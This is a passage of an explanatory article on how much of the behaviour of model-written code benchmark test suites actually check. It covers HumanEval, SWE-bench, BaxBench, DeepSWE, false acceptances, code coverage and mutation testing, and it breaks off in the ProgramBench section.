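# How well scenario test suites cover the behaviour of code written by language models

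## What does it mean for generated code to pass its tests?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to measure how well a model does this. A benchmark is a standard collection of programming problems, each with checks that a computer can run on the model's answer. A program that passes every check counts as a solution, and the model's score is the share of problems it solves. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, reports that nearly all of them rely on checks that their makers finalized at release. Those makers had to guess what mistakes models would make.

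The tests check only some of a program's behaviour, and the score does not indicate how much they leave unchecked.

### Running the code instead of comparing text

This kind of scoring largely follows HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python programming problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced to test Codex, an OpenAI model. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers take to be correct. Textual similarity is a poor guide to correctness because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same thing, while one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on similarity than right ones. So they ran the code and checked its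 answers, using a sealed-off environment in case the code did something harmful.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions, counting from zero. That instruction is the specification, the statement of what the program should do. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and sit in positions 0 and 2. A functional test runs the program on such a list and compares the result with the expected answer. The test suite is the full set of checks that decide whether the program passes. The oracle is whatever supplies the expected answer, in this case a person who worked out the sum. Trying more inputs is easy, but somebody or something has to know the right answer to each. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes supplying those answers as the less-studied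 and less-solved half of automated testing.

Whether a faulty program passes depends heavily on which inputs the suite contains. Suppose the specification asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from 0, and a model overlooks the word "odd" and adds up every number in an even position. Its program still returns the right answer on the specification's first two examples, 12 for 5, 8, 7, 1 and 9 for a list of five 3s. The third example, 30, 13, 24, 321, exposes the mistake because the right answer is 0 and the program returns 54.

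HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and a program must pass all of them. The usual score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass every functional test. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which gives the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n programs per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c that passed, and computed

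1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random are all failures. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, though the second figure assumes that somebody already holds the tests and can pick out the winner. That was 2021. Frontier models now score 95% or more on HumanEval, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, puts most of the remaining error down to flaws in the problems themselves.

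### From prompt to verdict

Newer benchmarks require changes to existing software. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and requests that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already dealt with. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened. It gave a bug in SymPy, an algebra library, as an example of a good problem. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1).

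To test a model on this bug, evaluators give it the user's report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair. In the runs described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the prompt also includes the tools the model may use, a limit on how much text it may produce, and an instruction not to modify the project's tests. The model then reads and edits the code and submits the changed version.

The model never sees the tests used to judge its change. These tests come from the project's own history and fall into two groups. Some failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The evaluator's software applies the model's change and runs both groups. The attempt counts as a success only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

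For kernS, the developers' repair came with one new check, which runs the function on the expression from the report and compares the result with the correct fraction. The check would accept any valid repair, and a reviewer gave it the best possible mark for that reason. It is not thorough, though, because a change that fixed this expression but left a similar one broken would also pass unless an older test caught it. Passing also leaves out much that a project's maintainers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many passing changes.

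### More behaviour than anyone can test

A program's behaviour space is everything it could do across all possible inputs, states and environments. This space is enormous even for tiny programs. A function that adds two 32-bit integers can receive 2³² values for each, which makes 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or roughly 18 billion billion. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

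In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) found that trying every possible input to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers, 2⁵⁴ pairs in all, would take the hardware of the day more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would now take about seven months, but every extra bit of input doubles the work. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit integers, and a program that reads a line of twenty characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, has about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible inputs.

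Those figures count only inputs. Barr and colleagues note that a program's behaviour can also change with its settings, the contents of its database, the state of attached devices and the limits on its resources. The textbook definition of testing, in *Chapter 4* of the software engineering guide SWEBOK, accordingly refers to a finite set of cases from a "usually infinite execution domain".

Dijkstra acknowledged that users will never try most of these inputs either, since the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications over its whole life. But nobody knows beforehand which ones it will perform, so he required all of them to be correct and concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

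In practice, a handful of tests catches more faults than these numbers suggest, because programs process most inputs in the same way. A function that adds incorrectly will usually do so for almost all inputs, so the first test or two will catch it. The faults that tests miss appear only under unusual conditions, which some people deliberately look for.

### The Calculator

The benchmark *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the server side of web applications, the part that runs on the owner's machine and answers visitors' requests, and checks whether the code works and is secure. A scenario describes a piece of software or a change that a model has to write. A task is a scenario with a set language, framework (a ready-made skeleton for web services, such as Django) and amount of code to write. Combining 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks gives 392 tasks.

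In the Calculator scenario, a user sends an arithmetic expression as text, and the service returns its value. For "1 + 2*3" it must return 7, multiplying before adding.

*BaxBench* shows two solutions. One passes the visitor's text to the programming language's built-in evaluator, a function that runs any text as program code. This is tempting because arithmetic such as "1 + 2*3" is already valid code, so the solution takes about one line. The other solution first parses the text into numbers and operations, and computes a result only if the text contains nothing except permitted arithmetic.

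Both services return 7 for "1 + 2*3" and 5 for "3 + 4 - 2", and they behave identically on ordinary arithmetic. They differ when a visitor sends program code instead of a sum. The version that parses its input refuses the code, while the other runs it with whatever access the service has to files, passwords and the network. That second version has a code execution vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands or code of their choosing on the machine that runs the program. A functional test that only sends sums and checks totals cannot detect this flaw.

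A security test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds. For a calculator program, the test can try code injection by submitting code instead of arithmetic. *BaxBench* ran security tests on programs written by 11 models from early 2025 or before. Of the Calculator programs that passed every functional test, 46% allowed code injection. Those models are now old, but the figure still gives an idea of how much a purely functional suite could miss in a simple program.

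The benchmark therefore reports a secure pass rate alongside pass@1. This rate is the share of single attempts that pass all functional tests and resist all security tests. It is an upper bound on the share of programs that are actually correct and secure, since a program that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the tests don't include.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes the suite. The unsafe calculator is one if the suite tests only sums and we take the specification to imply that visitors should not be able to take over the server, which few specifications state. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, includes a case without this ambiguity. The problem asks for people to be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply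 an email address, so neither would detect a program that still required one.

A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from SWE-bench Verified whose tests import a function named get_annotation. The developers chose that name in their fix, and the problem description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem but gives the function any other name fails at the import, before the tests check what its code does.

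Barr and colleagues define the same distinction formally. They imagine an oracle, G, that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle, D, is sound if it accepts only what G accepts, and complete if it accepts everything G accepts. False acceptances are failures of soundness, and false rejections are failures of completeness. In general no test oracle is both sound and complete, and improving one property can weaken the other. Extra checks may catch more wrong programs, but they will also reject correct ones if they copy incidental details of the reference solution.

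Tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Outside trivial cases, there is no perfect judge of correctness, so counting these errors requires a second judge that may also be mistaken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports one such count. Datacurve had a language model assess attempts at 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong programs 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve reported rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own rival benchmark, so the comparison calls for some caution. There is little doubt that both errors occur in SWE-Bench Pro, since the individual cases are available to read.

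### Missing scenarios and missing behaviours

A benchmark can leave behaviour untested because it lacks the relevant scenarios or because the tests within a scenario are incomplete. The registration problem came from incomplete tests, since the benchmark included the right piece of software but its tests skipped the behaviour in question. SWE-bench also lacks scenarios, because it draws on only 12 Python projects. Even better tests could reveal nothing about kinds of software that those projects do not contain. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of what the company wanted to know about models' autonomy, and that other evaluations had to supplement it.

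How well *BaxBench* covers code injection depends on both its choice of scenarios and the tests within each one. The benchmark lists that weakness for only 3 of its 28 scenarios, because most web services give an attacker no obvious opening for it. Without those three, the benchmark would have no test for code injection, even though 25 scenarios would remain. The 46% would also go unmeasured if the benchmark kept the Calculator scenario but dropped its security test.

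Averaging across scenarios makes such failures even harder to notice. If all 28 scenarios have equal weight and every Calculator program passes its functional tests, then the 46% of those programs that are open to attack lower the overall secure pass rate by only 46/28, or about 1.6 percentage points.

### What depends on the score

Companies use these scores to make decisions as well as to advertise. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) states that the results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

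The same article estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they check too little, and it withdraws OpenAI's earlier advice to use the benchmark. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks blocked every attempt, no model could have scored much above 70%. At least roughly ten points of the top score therefore come from tasks that the auditors consider broken, and the score alone does not show whether the programs that passed those tasks work.

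False rejections make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a company to release it with fewer safeguards than it needs. If tests produce false acceptances, the model's code looks more dependable than it is. For example, a business that put the one-line calculator online because it passed its tests would let any visitor run code on its server.

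## How are the scenarios and their functional tests chosen?

Benchmark designers choose problems that already come with tests, or pay people to write both the problems and the tests. They have mostly used four sources: short handwritten exercises, programming contests, the history of open-source projects, and larger tasks that engineers write for evaluation. None of these is a random sample of the work people give to models, so each score measures performance only on the kind of work its source supplied.

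### Exercises written by hand

HumanEval's problems had to be new because Codex had trained on much of GitHub. Chen and colleagues noted that GitHub already held more than ten collections of solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, and that some of those problems were in APPS, a benchmark from the same year. A model tested on them could have been recalling the answers. The new problems resemble easy job interview questions, and each asks for one standalone Python function.

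*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar set built at about the same time, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Google researchers asked crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write its 974 problems. For each problem, the worker supplied a short description, a function that solved it, and three tests that the function passed. The solutions average 6.8 lines. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved processing lists.

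Three tests can miss many errors. One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (2 × 37 − 1). The tests expect "false" for 70 and 23 and "true" for 73, so a function that only checked whether the number was greater than 70 would pass all three. The prompt also includes every test used to evaluate the code. Austin and colleagues ran further tests that were not in the prompt and found that the model's solutions usually passed those too.

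When one person writes the description, the solution and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in all three. Austin and colleagues found vague descriptions, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, and tests that matched oddities in the worker's own solution. They edited and pruned part of the set by hand, which gave 426 checked problems. A good part of their model's earlier failures came from the way the workers had posed the problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, its score rose from 63% to 79% after the editing.

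Both sets consist of beginners' exercises in a single language. The programs don't use a database or network connection, and there is no older code they might break.

### Contest problems and their secret tests

Programming contests offer harder problems and more demanding tests. The organizers' software, called the judge, runs each submitted program on inputs that the contestant has not seen. *CodeHacker* (2026) lists the programs used to prepare a contest's tests. A generator produces inputs, a validator confirms that they obey the limits in the problem statement, and a checker decides whether an output is right. Some Codeforces rounds also allow "hacks", in which contestants supply an input that makes someone else's program fail. The other sources have no such routine for finding tests that break particular programs.

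Researchers can collect the problem statements but generally cannot get the judge's private tests, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes, so they have to build substitutes. For CodeContests, the dataset introduced in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's researchers slightly altered existing test inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input and kept the input if all 30 produced the same output, which became the expected answer. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. The new tests, together with some filtering of the problems, cut their estimate of false acceptances from 62% to 4%.

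When a problem has several right answers, as when any shortest route through a maze is acceptable, correct programs can give different outputs, and the researchers then cannot use the test. Altered inputs also tend to resemble the originals, so the tests may miss a fault that appears only on a very different input.

More recent datasets use language models to write the generators. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) includes one prompt for a generator of random inputs and another for a generator of adversarial inputs, which are meant to make faulty programs fail. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaces all of the CodeContests tests with the output of new generators and validators, in ready-made suites that average between 25 and 98 tests per problem. *AutoCode* (2025) assesses substitute tests by how often they agree with the official verdicts. Its larger set of problems came from datasets that had already filtered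 out some awkward cases, including interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, so it adds 720 recent Codeforces problems without filtering. Substitute tests that agree closely with the official verdicts will also repeat any mistakes the judge makes.

Contest problems are self-contained puzzles with an exact statement and a fixed input format. Austin and colleagues suspected that their wording hides the underlying algorithm. If so, a contest score partly measures skill at decoding puzzles. The validator also removes every input that breaks the stated rules, which is fair to contestants but leaves the suite with no tests of how a program handles invalid input. If the calculator service described earlier were a contest problem, every test would send it a well-formed sum.

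### Fixes taken from open-source projects

The bug reports and requests in SWE-bench come from GitHub, where users file them as "issues" and developers propose changes in "pull requests", which the project's maintainers may merge into the software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular projects among the 100 most downloaded Python packages. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed at least one test file. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped the candidate if the software would not install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

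The selection steps exclude less popular projects, fixes that arrived without a test, and changes made without an issue. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. The number of problems also varies widely by project. Django, a web framework, has 850 and SymPy, an algebra library, has 386, which together make up 54% of the benchmark. Flask, another web framework, has 11.

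*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a much larger collection, gives a better idea of how selective these conditions are. It started with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 projects and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, or roughly one task for every 900 pull requests. Requiring tests removed a large share, and requiring a linked issue as well cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten. The automated setup then installed only about 20% of the projects on the first attempt. The remaining tasks come from documented, tested work in software that a machine can install without much help. They leave out untested code, which is a large part of what developers maintain.

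Each problem usually has few tests that check the fix itself. In the median SWE-bench problem, one test has to go from failing to passing, and 51 others have to keep passing. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the same data, reports an average of 2.9 new tests per pull request, about two-thirds of which fail before the fix and pass after it.

SWE-bench also takes the 51 tests only from the test files that the original pull request edited, so a change that fixes the reported bug but breaks a feature elsewhere in the project can still pass. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, ran each project's full suite when selecting problems and rejected any pull request whose fix made a passing test fail.

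### Why a pull request's tests fit one patch

A developer who adds a test to a pull request usually already has the fix. The test confirms that this fix works and will fail if a later change undoes it. It does not have to determine whether the fix is acceptable, because other developers can read the code and discuss it. OpenAI says SWE-Bench Pro has problems partly because developers wrote its tests to validate a specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

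The selection procedure does not correct for this. Requiring one test to fail just before the fix and pass just after it shows that the suite can distinguish one wrong program from one right program. It does not show how the suite would handle the many other changes a model might submit, including half-finished fixes, fixes that break something else, and correct fixes that work differently. A single check of one example would meet the requirement, as would a suite that separated all the right programs from all the wrong ones.

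A test can be tied closely to one patch, as in a problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" argument. A model given this report might reasonably make the argument work, but the developers had decided to phase it out. Their test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on while discussing the pull request. According to OpenAI, a model that sees only the report has almost no chance of passing. The kernS test described earlier has the opposite weakness, since it checks only the expression in the user's report.

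To address part of this issue, Jimenez and colleagues removed candidates whose tests stopped with errors typical of a missing name, since a model cannot predict what the developers called a new function, but the get_annotation problem still got into the benchmark.

### Screening by people

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and dropped any problem with a 2 or a 3, along with those that had other major flaws. This removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the problems that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The reviewers estimated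 that 196 of the 500 take less than 15 minutes and 45 take more than an hour.

Both ratings concern whether a problem is fair to the model. Reviewers could mention in a free-text field that a test was easy to cheat, but they did not rate how many wrong programs it would let through. The screening made correct solutions more likely to pass the tests in Verified, but it did much less to stop incomplete ones from passing. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports that many of the problems models kept failing still had tests that rejected correct solutions.

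In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) aimed to collect larger changes from less familiar code. They noted that 161 of Verified's 500 problems need changes to only one or two lines, and they excluded trivial edits of up to about ten lines. Their reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of the 1,865 problems, 731 are public and come from 11 projects. Another 858 come from 12 different projects and stay private, so that researchers can later check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The last 276 come from 18 private codebases that the researchers acquired from startups. No project supplies more than 100 problems, so none dominates as Django does in SWE-bench.

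For the public and held-out sets, Deng and colleagues used only projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects' code. OpenAI later found some signs that models had seen the problems, though far fewer than for Verified.

SWE-Bench Pro built its problems from pairs of consecutive saved versions of a project, so it does not need an issue to start from. It separated the difference between the two versions into tests and a reference solution. People then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements based on what the tests check, and where necessary they named the functions that the tests expect. The tests were run several times against the reference solution, and problems with inconsistent results were dropped. Human reviewers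 removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. These steps bring the description and the tests closer together, but no step adds tests for behaviour that the original developers left unchecked, so gaps in their testing stay in the benchmark.

The choice of projects greatly affects scores. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. The models may also have seen the public projects in training, and these results cannot separate the two explanations. Newer models score far higher on the public set, but those scores may still overstate how well a model will do on a company's private code.

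### Tasks written for evaluation

Datacurve, a startup, released DeepSWE in May 2026 with 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. The tasks are new, and their solutions were never added to the projects. Epoch AI notes that this limits the chance that a model has trained on them. Each task comes with a description, a fixed starting version of the project, hidden tests and a reference solution. According to DeepSWE's documentation, the tests check the behaviour in the description and accept any program that behaves correctly, whatever its functions are called. The project's existing tests must also keep passing.

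A developer testing a finished fix can write tests that rely on its details. Whoever writes a DeepSWE test knows that models will submit many different programs, and has to work out what all the correct ones have in common. That ought to produce better tests, and Datacurve's own audit, described earlier, found low error rates. But a test writer can still forget a case, and one who leaves it out of the description will probably leave it out of the tests too.

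*The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent inventory, counts about 5,133 hidden tests. The median task has 38, though 17 tasks have five or fewer. SWE-bench's median is one fail-to-pass test, but its tasks are also much smaller. The median SWE-bench fix changes about 15 lines, while the median DeepSWE reference solution adds 612, which works out at one new test for every 16 lines. Comparing medians is crude, and one test can check far more than another, but most of the increase in tests seems to reflect the size of the tasks.

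DeepSWE also covers a different kind of work from SWE-bench, which consists mostly of bug fixes. The catalogue classes 106 of the 113 tasks as feature requests and four as bug fixes. TypeScript, Go and Python account for 103 tasks. VentureBeat notes that the benchmark has no Java or C++ and little work on finding bugs or on refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. All the projects are open source and have at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

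Other sets fill some of these gaps. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), SWE-Bench ProMax has 170 refactoring tasks in seven languages, and experts selected them from real changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* (September 2026) describes a benchmark of 34 very long tasks, each with a budget of 20 hours. One task is to rebuild the version-control program git in another programming language. Sets this small can include only a few examples of any kind of software, and each of the 34 tasks accounts for almost three percentage points of the score.

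### How often benchmark makers check coverage

A simple way to look for gaps in a test suite is to measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Most benchmark makers do not report measuring it. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *How Should I Build A Benchmark?*, reviewed 274 code benchmarks from the previous decade and found that the makers of only 8.7% had considered test coverage when they used tests to judge answers. A later version of the review, extended to 672 benchmarks, found that the makers of 15.9% had considered and reported coverage, while those of 82.5% had not considered it. The practice may be spreading, but the number of benchmarks whose makers did not consider coverage also rose, from 24 in 2023 to 123 in 2025.

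These figures come from what the papers state. The reviewers looked for mentions of coverage, test adequacy or unusual cases, so they would have missed a team that measured coverage but didn't report it. Such teams are unlikely to account for most of the 82.5%.

The review also found that 58% of the first 274 benchmarks involved Python and that code generation was by far the most common task. In a survey of 49 researchers, more than 15% did not know that a benchmark's data should represent the work the benchmark is meant to measure. Cao and colleagues found that others knew about good practices but skipped them for lack of time. The resulting flaws can spread, because more than 18% of the 274 benchmarks had supplied data for later ones.

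## How can one measure how much a suite covers?

Researchers cannot directly measure what share of a program's possible behaviour a suite tests, so they instead count the lines of code it runs, the deliberately inserted faults it catches, the known wrong programs it rejects, or the combinations of settings it tries. A suite can score well on one of these counts and badly on another.

### Lines and branches

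Line coverage, the simplest form of code coverage, is

lines that ran / lines that could run.

Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions that the tests reach. An "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false.

A test suite can fully cover a program and still miss a bug. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that converts a number to another base, so that 8 in base 3 becomes "22". *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reproduces GPT-3.5's solution, a loop that adds a digit for as long as the number is above zero. If the number is 0, the loop never starts, and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". HumanEval's tests never try 0, so the program passed. Testing only 8 in base 3 runs every line and makes the loop's condition both true and false, which gives 100% line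 and branch coverage. Coverage doesn't reveal the bug because it measures only the code that was written, and this program has no code to handle zero.

The coverage figure depends on which program one measures. The correct version that Wang and colleagues give has a separate line that returns "0", and a coverage tool would report that HumanEval's tests never run it. Benchmark makers usually have to measure coverage on a reference solution, because the models' programs don't exist yet.

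That only helps where the reference solution has separate code for the case. In another HumanEval problem, the task is to count the different characters in a text, ignoring case. The correct solution is one line that changes the text to lower case and counts the different characters. InCoder, a model from 2022, left out the change to lower case. A test with "abc" runs all of the correct solution, so coverage reaches 100%, but both programs return 3. A text such as "Aa" is needed to tell them apart.

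Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. A test that ignores the program's output gets as much coverage as one that compares every character of it. Even careful checks don't help if the inputs are all alike, and coverage doesn't reveal this, since the unsafe one-line calculator described earlier reaches full coverage with its first sum.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

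A suite cannot find a fault in code it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is harder to interpret. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from each program's own tests, 31,000 suites in all. They measured each suite's coverage and ran the suite on thousands of mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change. They judged a suite's effectiveness by the share of mutants it rejected.

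Across suites of different sizes, coverage and effectiveness rose together, with a correlation between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. But a bigger suite runs more code and has more chances to reject a mutant. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell to roughly zero.

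Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than counting statements. One of them closely resembles the kind that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find code that needs more tests, but that a developer who aims for a fixed percentage is unlikely to produce an effective suite.

Gopinath and colleagues reported a different result at the same conference. In about 250 Java projects with one suite each, they found that statement coverage predicted the share of rejected mutants well and that adding suite size did not improve the prediction. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a summary of that work, points out that developers seldom compare several suites for one program; they have one suite and want to know if it is any good. Many programmers nevertheless took the other paper to mean that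 coverage is little more informative than a count of the tests. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), by a researcher in mutation analysis, replies to their discussions.

The fullest reply came from Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They object that developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a fixed number such as 100. If adding tests raises coverage and higher coverage helps find faults, then holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the effect one wanted to measure.

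They also found a statistical problem in a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which had compared suites of equal size by whether they detected particular real bugs. Detection is a yes-or-no matter, and its correlation with a normally distributed score cannot exceed

exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of suites that detect the bug and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the bug and 0.58 when nine in ten do. For one bug, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected it, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then look moderate. This criticism has less force against the 2014 paper, which measured effectiveness as a share of mutants and not as a yes or no.

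Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real bugs. They built suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it raised coverage, or only if it rejected a new mutant, and compared them with random suites of the same size. Both methods detected more bugs than random choice, which seems fair evidence that coverage is a useful guide to choosing tests. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until no test could raise it further, but it reached that point early, and mutants still identified useful tests after that.

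Those experiments mostly used tests that people wrote. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the comparison with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. Each model wrote one suite from the buggy version and another from the repaired one. When the models were given correct code, coverage and the share of rejected mutants helped show which models wrote better tests, even among suites of equal size. When they were given buggy code, coverage did not reliably show whether the tests would expose the bug. The result for correct code applies to benchmark makers who generate tests from a reference solution, as long as that solution is right.

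### Deliberate faults

The mutation score turns the mutants from these experiments into a measure of their own:

mutants that the suite rejects / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

A tool makes the mutants through edits such as changing a constant, reversing a condition or deleting a call. In the problem about different characters, it could delete the conversion to lower case. A suite that tested only "abc" would accept that mutant, so the score would reveal a gap despite full coverage.

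An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can reject it. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero by ones and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 behaves the same way. No general procedure can identify all such mutants, and checking them by hand is slow. In their study, Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the complete suite failed to reject was equivalent. This assumption classed 35% of one program's mutants as equivalent, though some of these were probably real faults that the suite missed.

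When DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the idea of mutation testing in 1978, they relied on two assumptions, both described in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021). The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is correct or only slightly different from correct code. The coupling effect is the assumption that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones. The 2021 paper describes several rigorous studies that support the coupling effect, but calls the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive.

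Language models may fit the competent programmer hypothesis even less well. Wang and colleagues examined 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems from six models released in 2022 and 2023. Most errors spanned several lines and needed substantial rewriting to fix. Some solutions contained only comments. However, four weak models produced 497 of the 557 solutions and GPT-4 produced 18, so the result is poor evidence of how current models go wrong.

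Big errors also matter less than one would expect from how many there are, because almost any test will catch a program that misunderstands the whole problem. The wrong programs that pass a suite tend to be nearly right. For example, GPT-3.5's base converter is close to what a tool would produce by deleting the zero case from a correct solution.

It is less clear that ordinary mutants represent enough of these near misses. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measured how many mutants were coupled to real bugs, meaning that tests gave similar results on both. The share ranged from 23.5% to 47.3% for traditional tools and reached 52.0% for mutants written by language models. Coupling to security flaws appears to be much rarer. *LLMorpheus* (2024), which presents a model-based tool, cites a study of 45 known vulnerabilities in which only 1.17% of the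 mutants that tests could reject were strongly coupled to the vulnerabilities. A suite could therefore have an excellent mutation score and still miss most of the important security flaws.

Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, looked for mutants that pass the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP but fail EvalPlus, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. Such a mutant is a real fault that the original suite does not detect. The success rates were 4.4% and 5.7% for a rule-based tool, and 12.2% and 23.0% for a language model that was given only the code. A model that was also given the existing tests did far better, since it could target the gaps in them. The mutation score therefore depends heavily on what generates the mutants, and is hard to interpret without that information.

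### Coverage and dummy programs in ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An AI agent runs the original program, which serves as the oracle, on many inputs and turns what it observes into tests. The agent keeps measuring line coverage and writes more tests for code that has not yet run. This produced a median of 770 tests per task in the final benchmark, whereas asking for a complete suite in one go had given about 28.

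In a sample of 100 projects, the generated suites ran 79.7% of the original program's lines on average, against 56.8% for the developers' own tests. However, the developers' figure includes many tests of single functions, which serve a different purpose. Twelve of the projects also had developer-written suites that tested the whole program from outside. On those twelve, the developers' suites ran 66.1% of the lines and the generated suites 62.2%, and on four of them the generated suites trailed by more than ten percentage points. For Doxygen, a documentation tool, the generated suite ran only 13% of the lines.

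To find out whether the tests checked anything, Yang, Lieret and colleagues ran them on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. The dummy pass rate is

tests that the dummy passes / all tests for the task.

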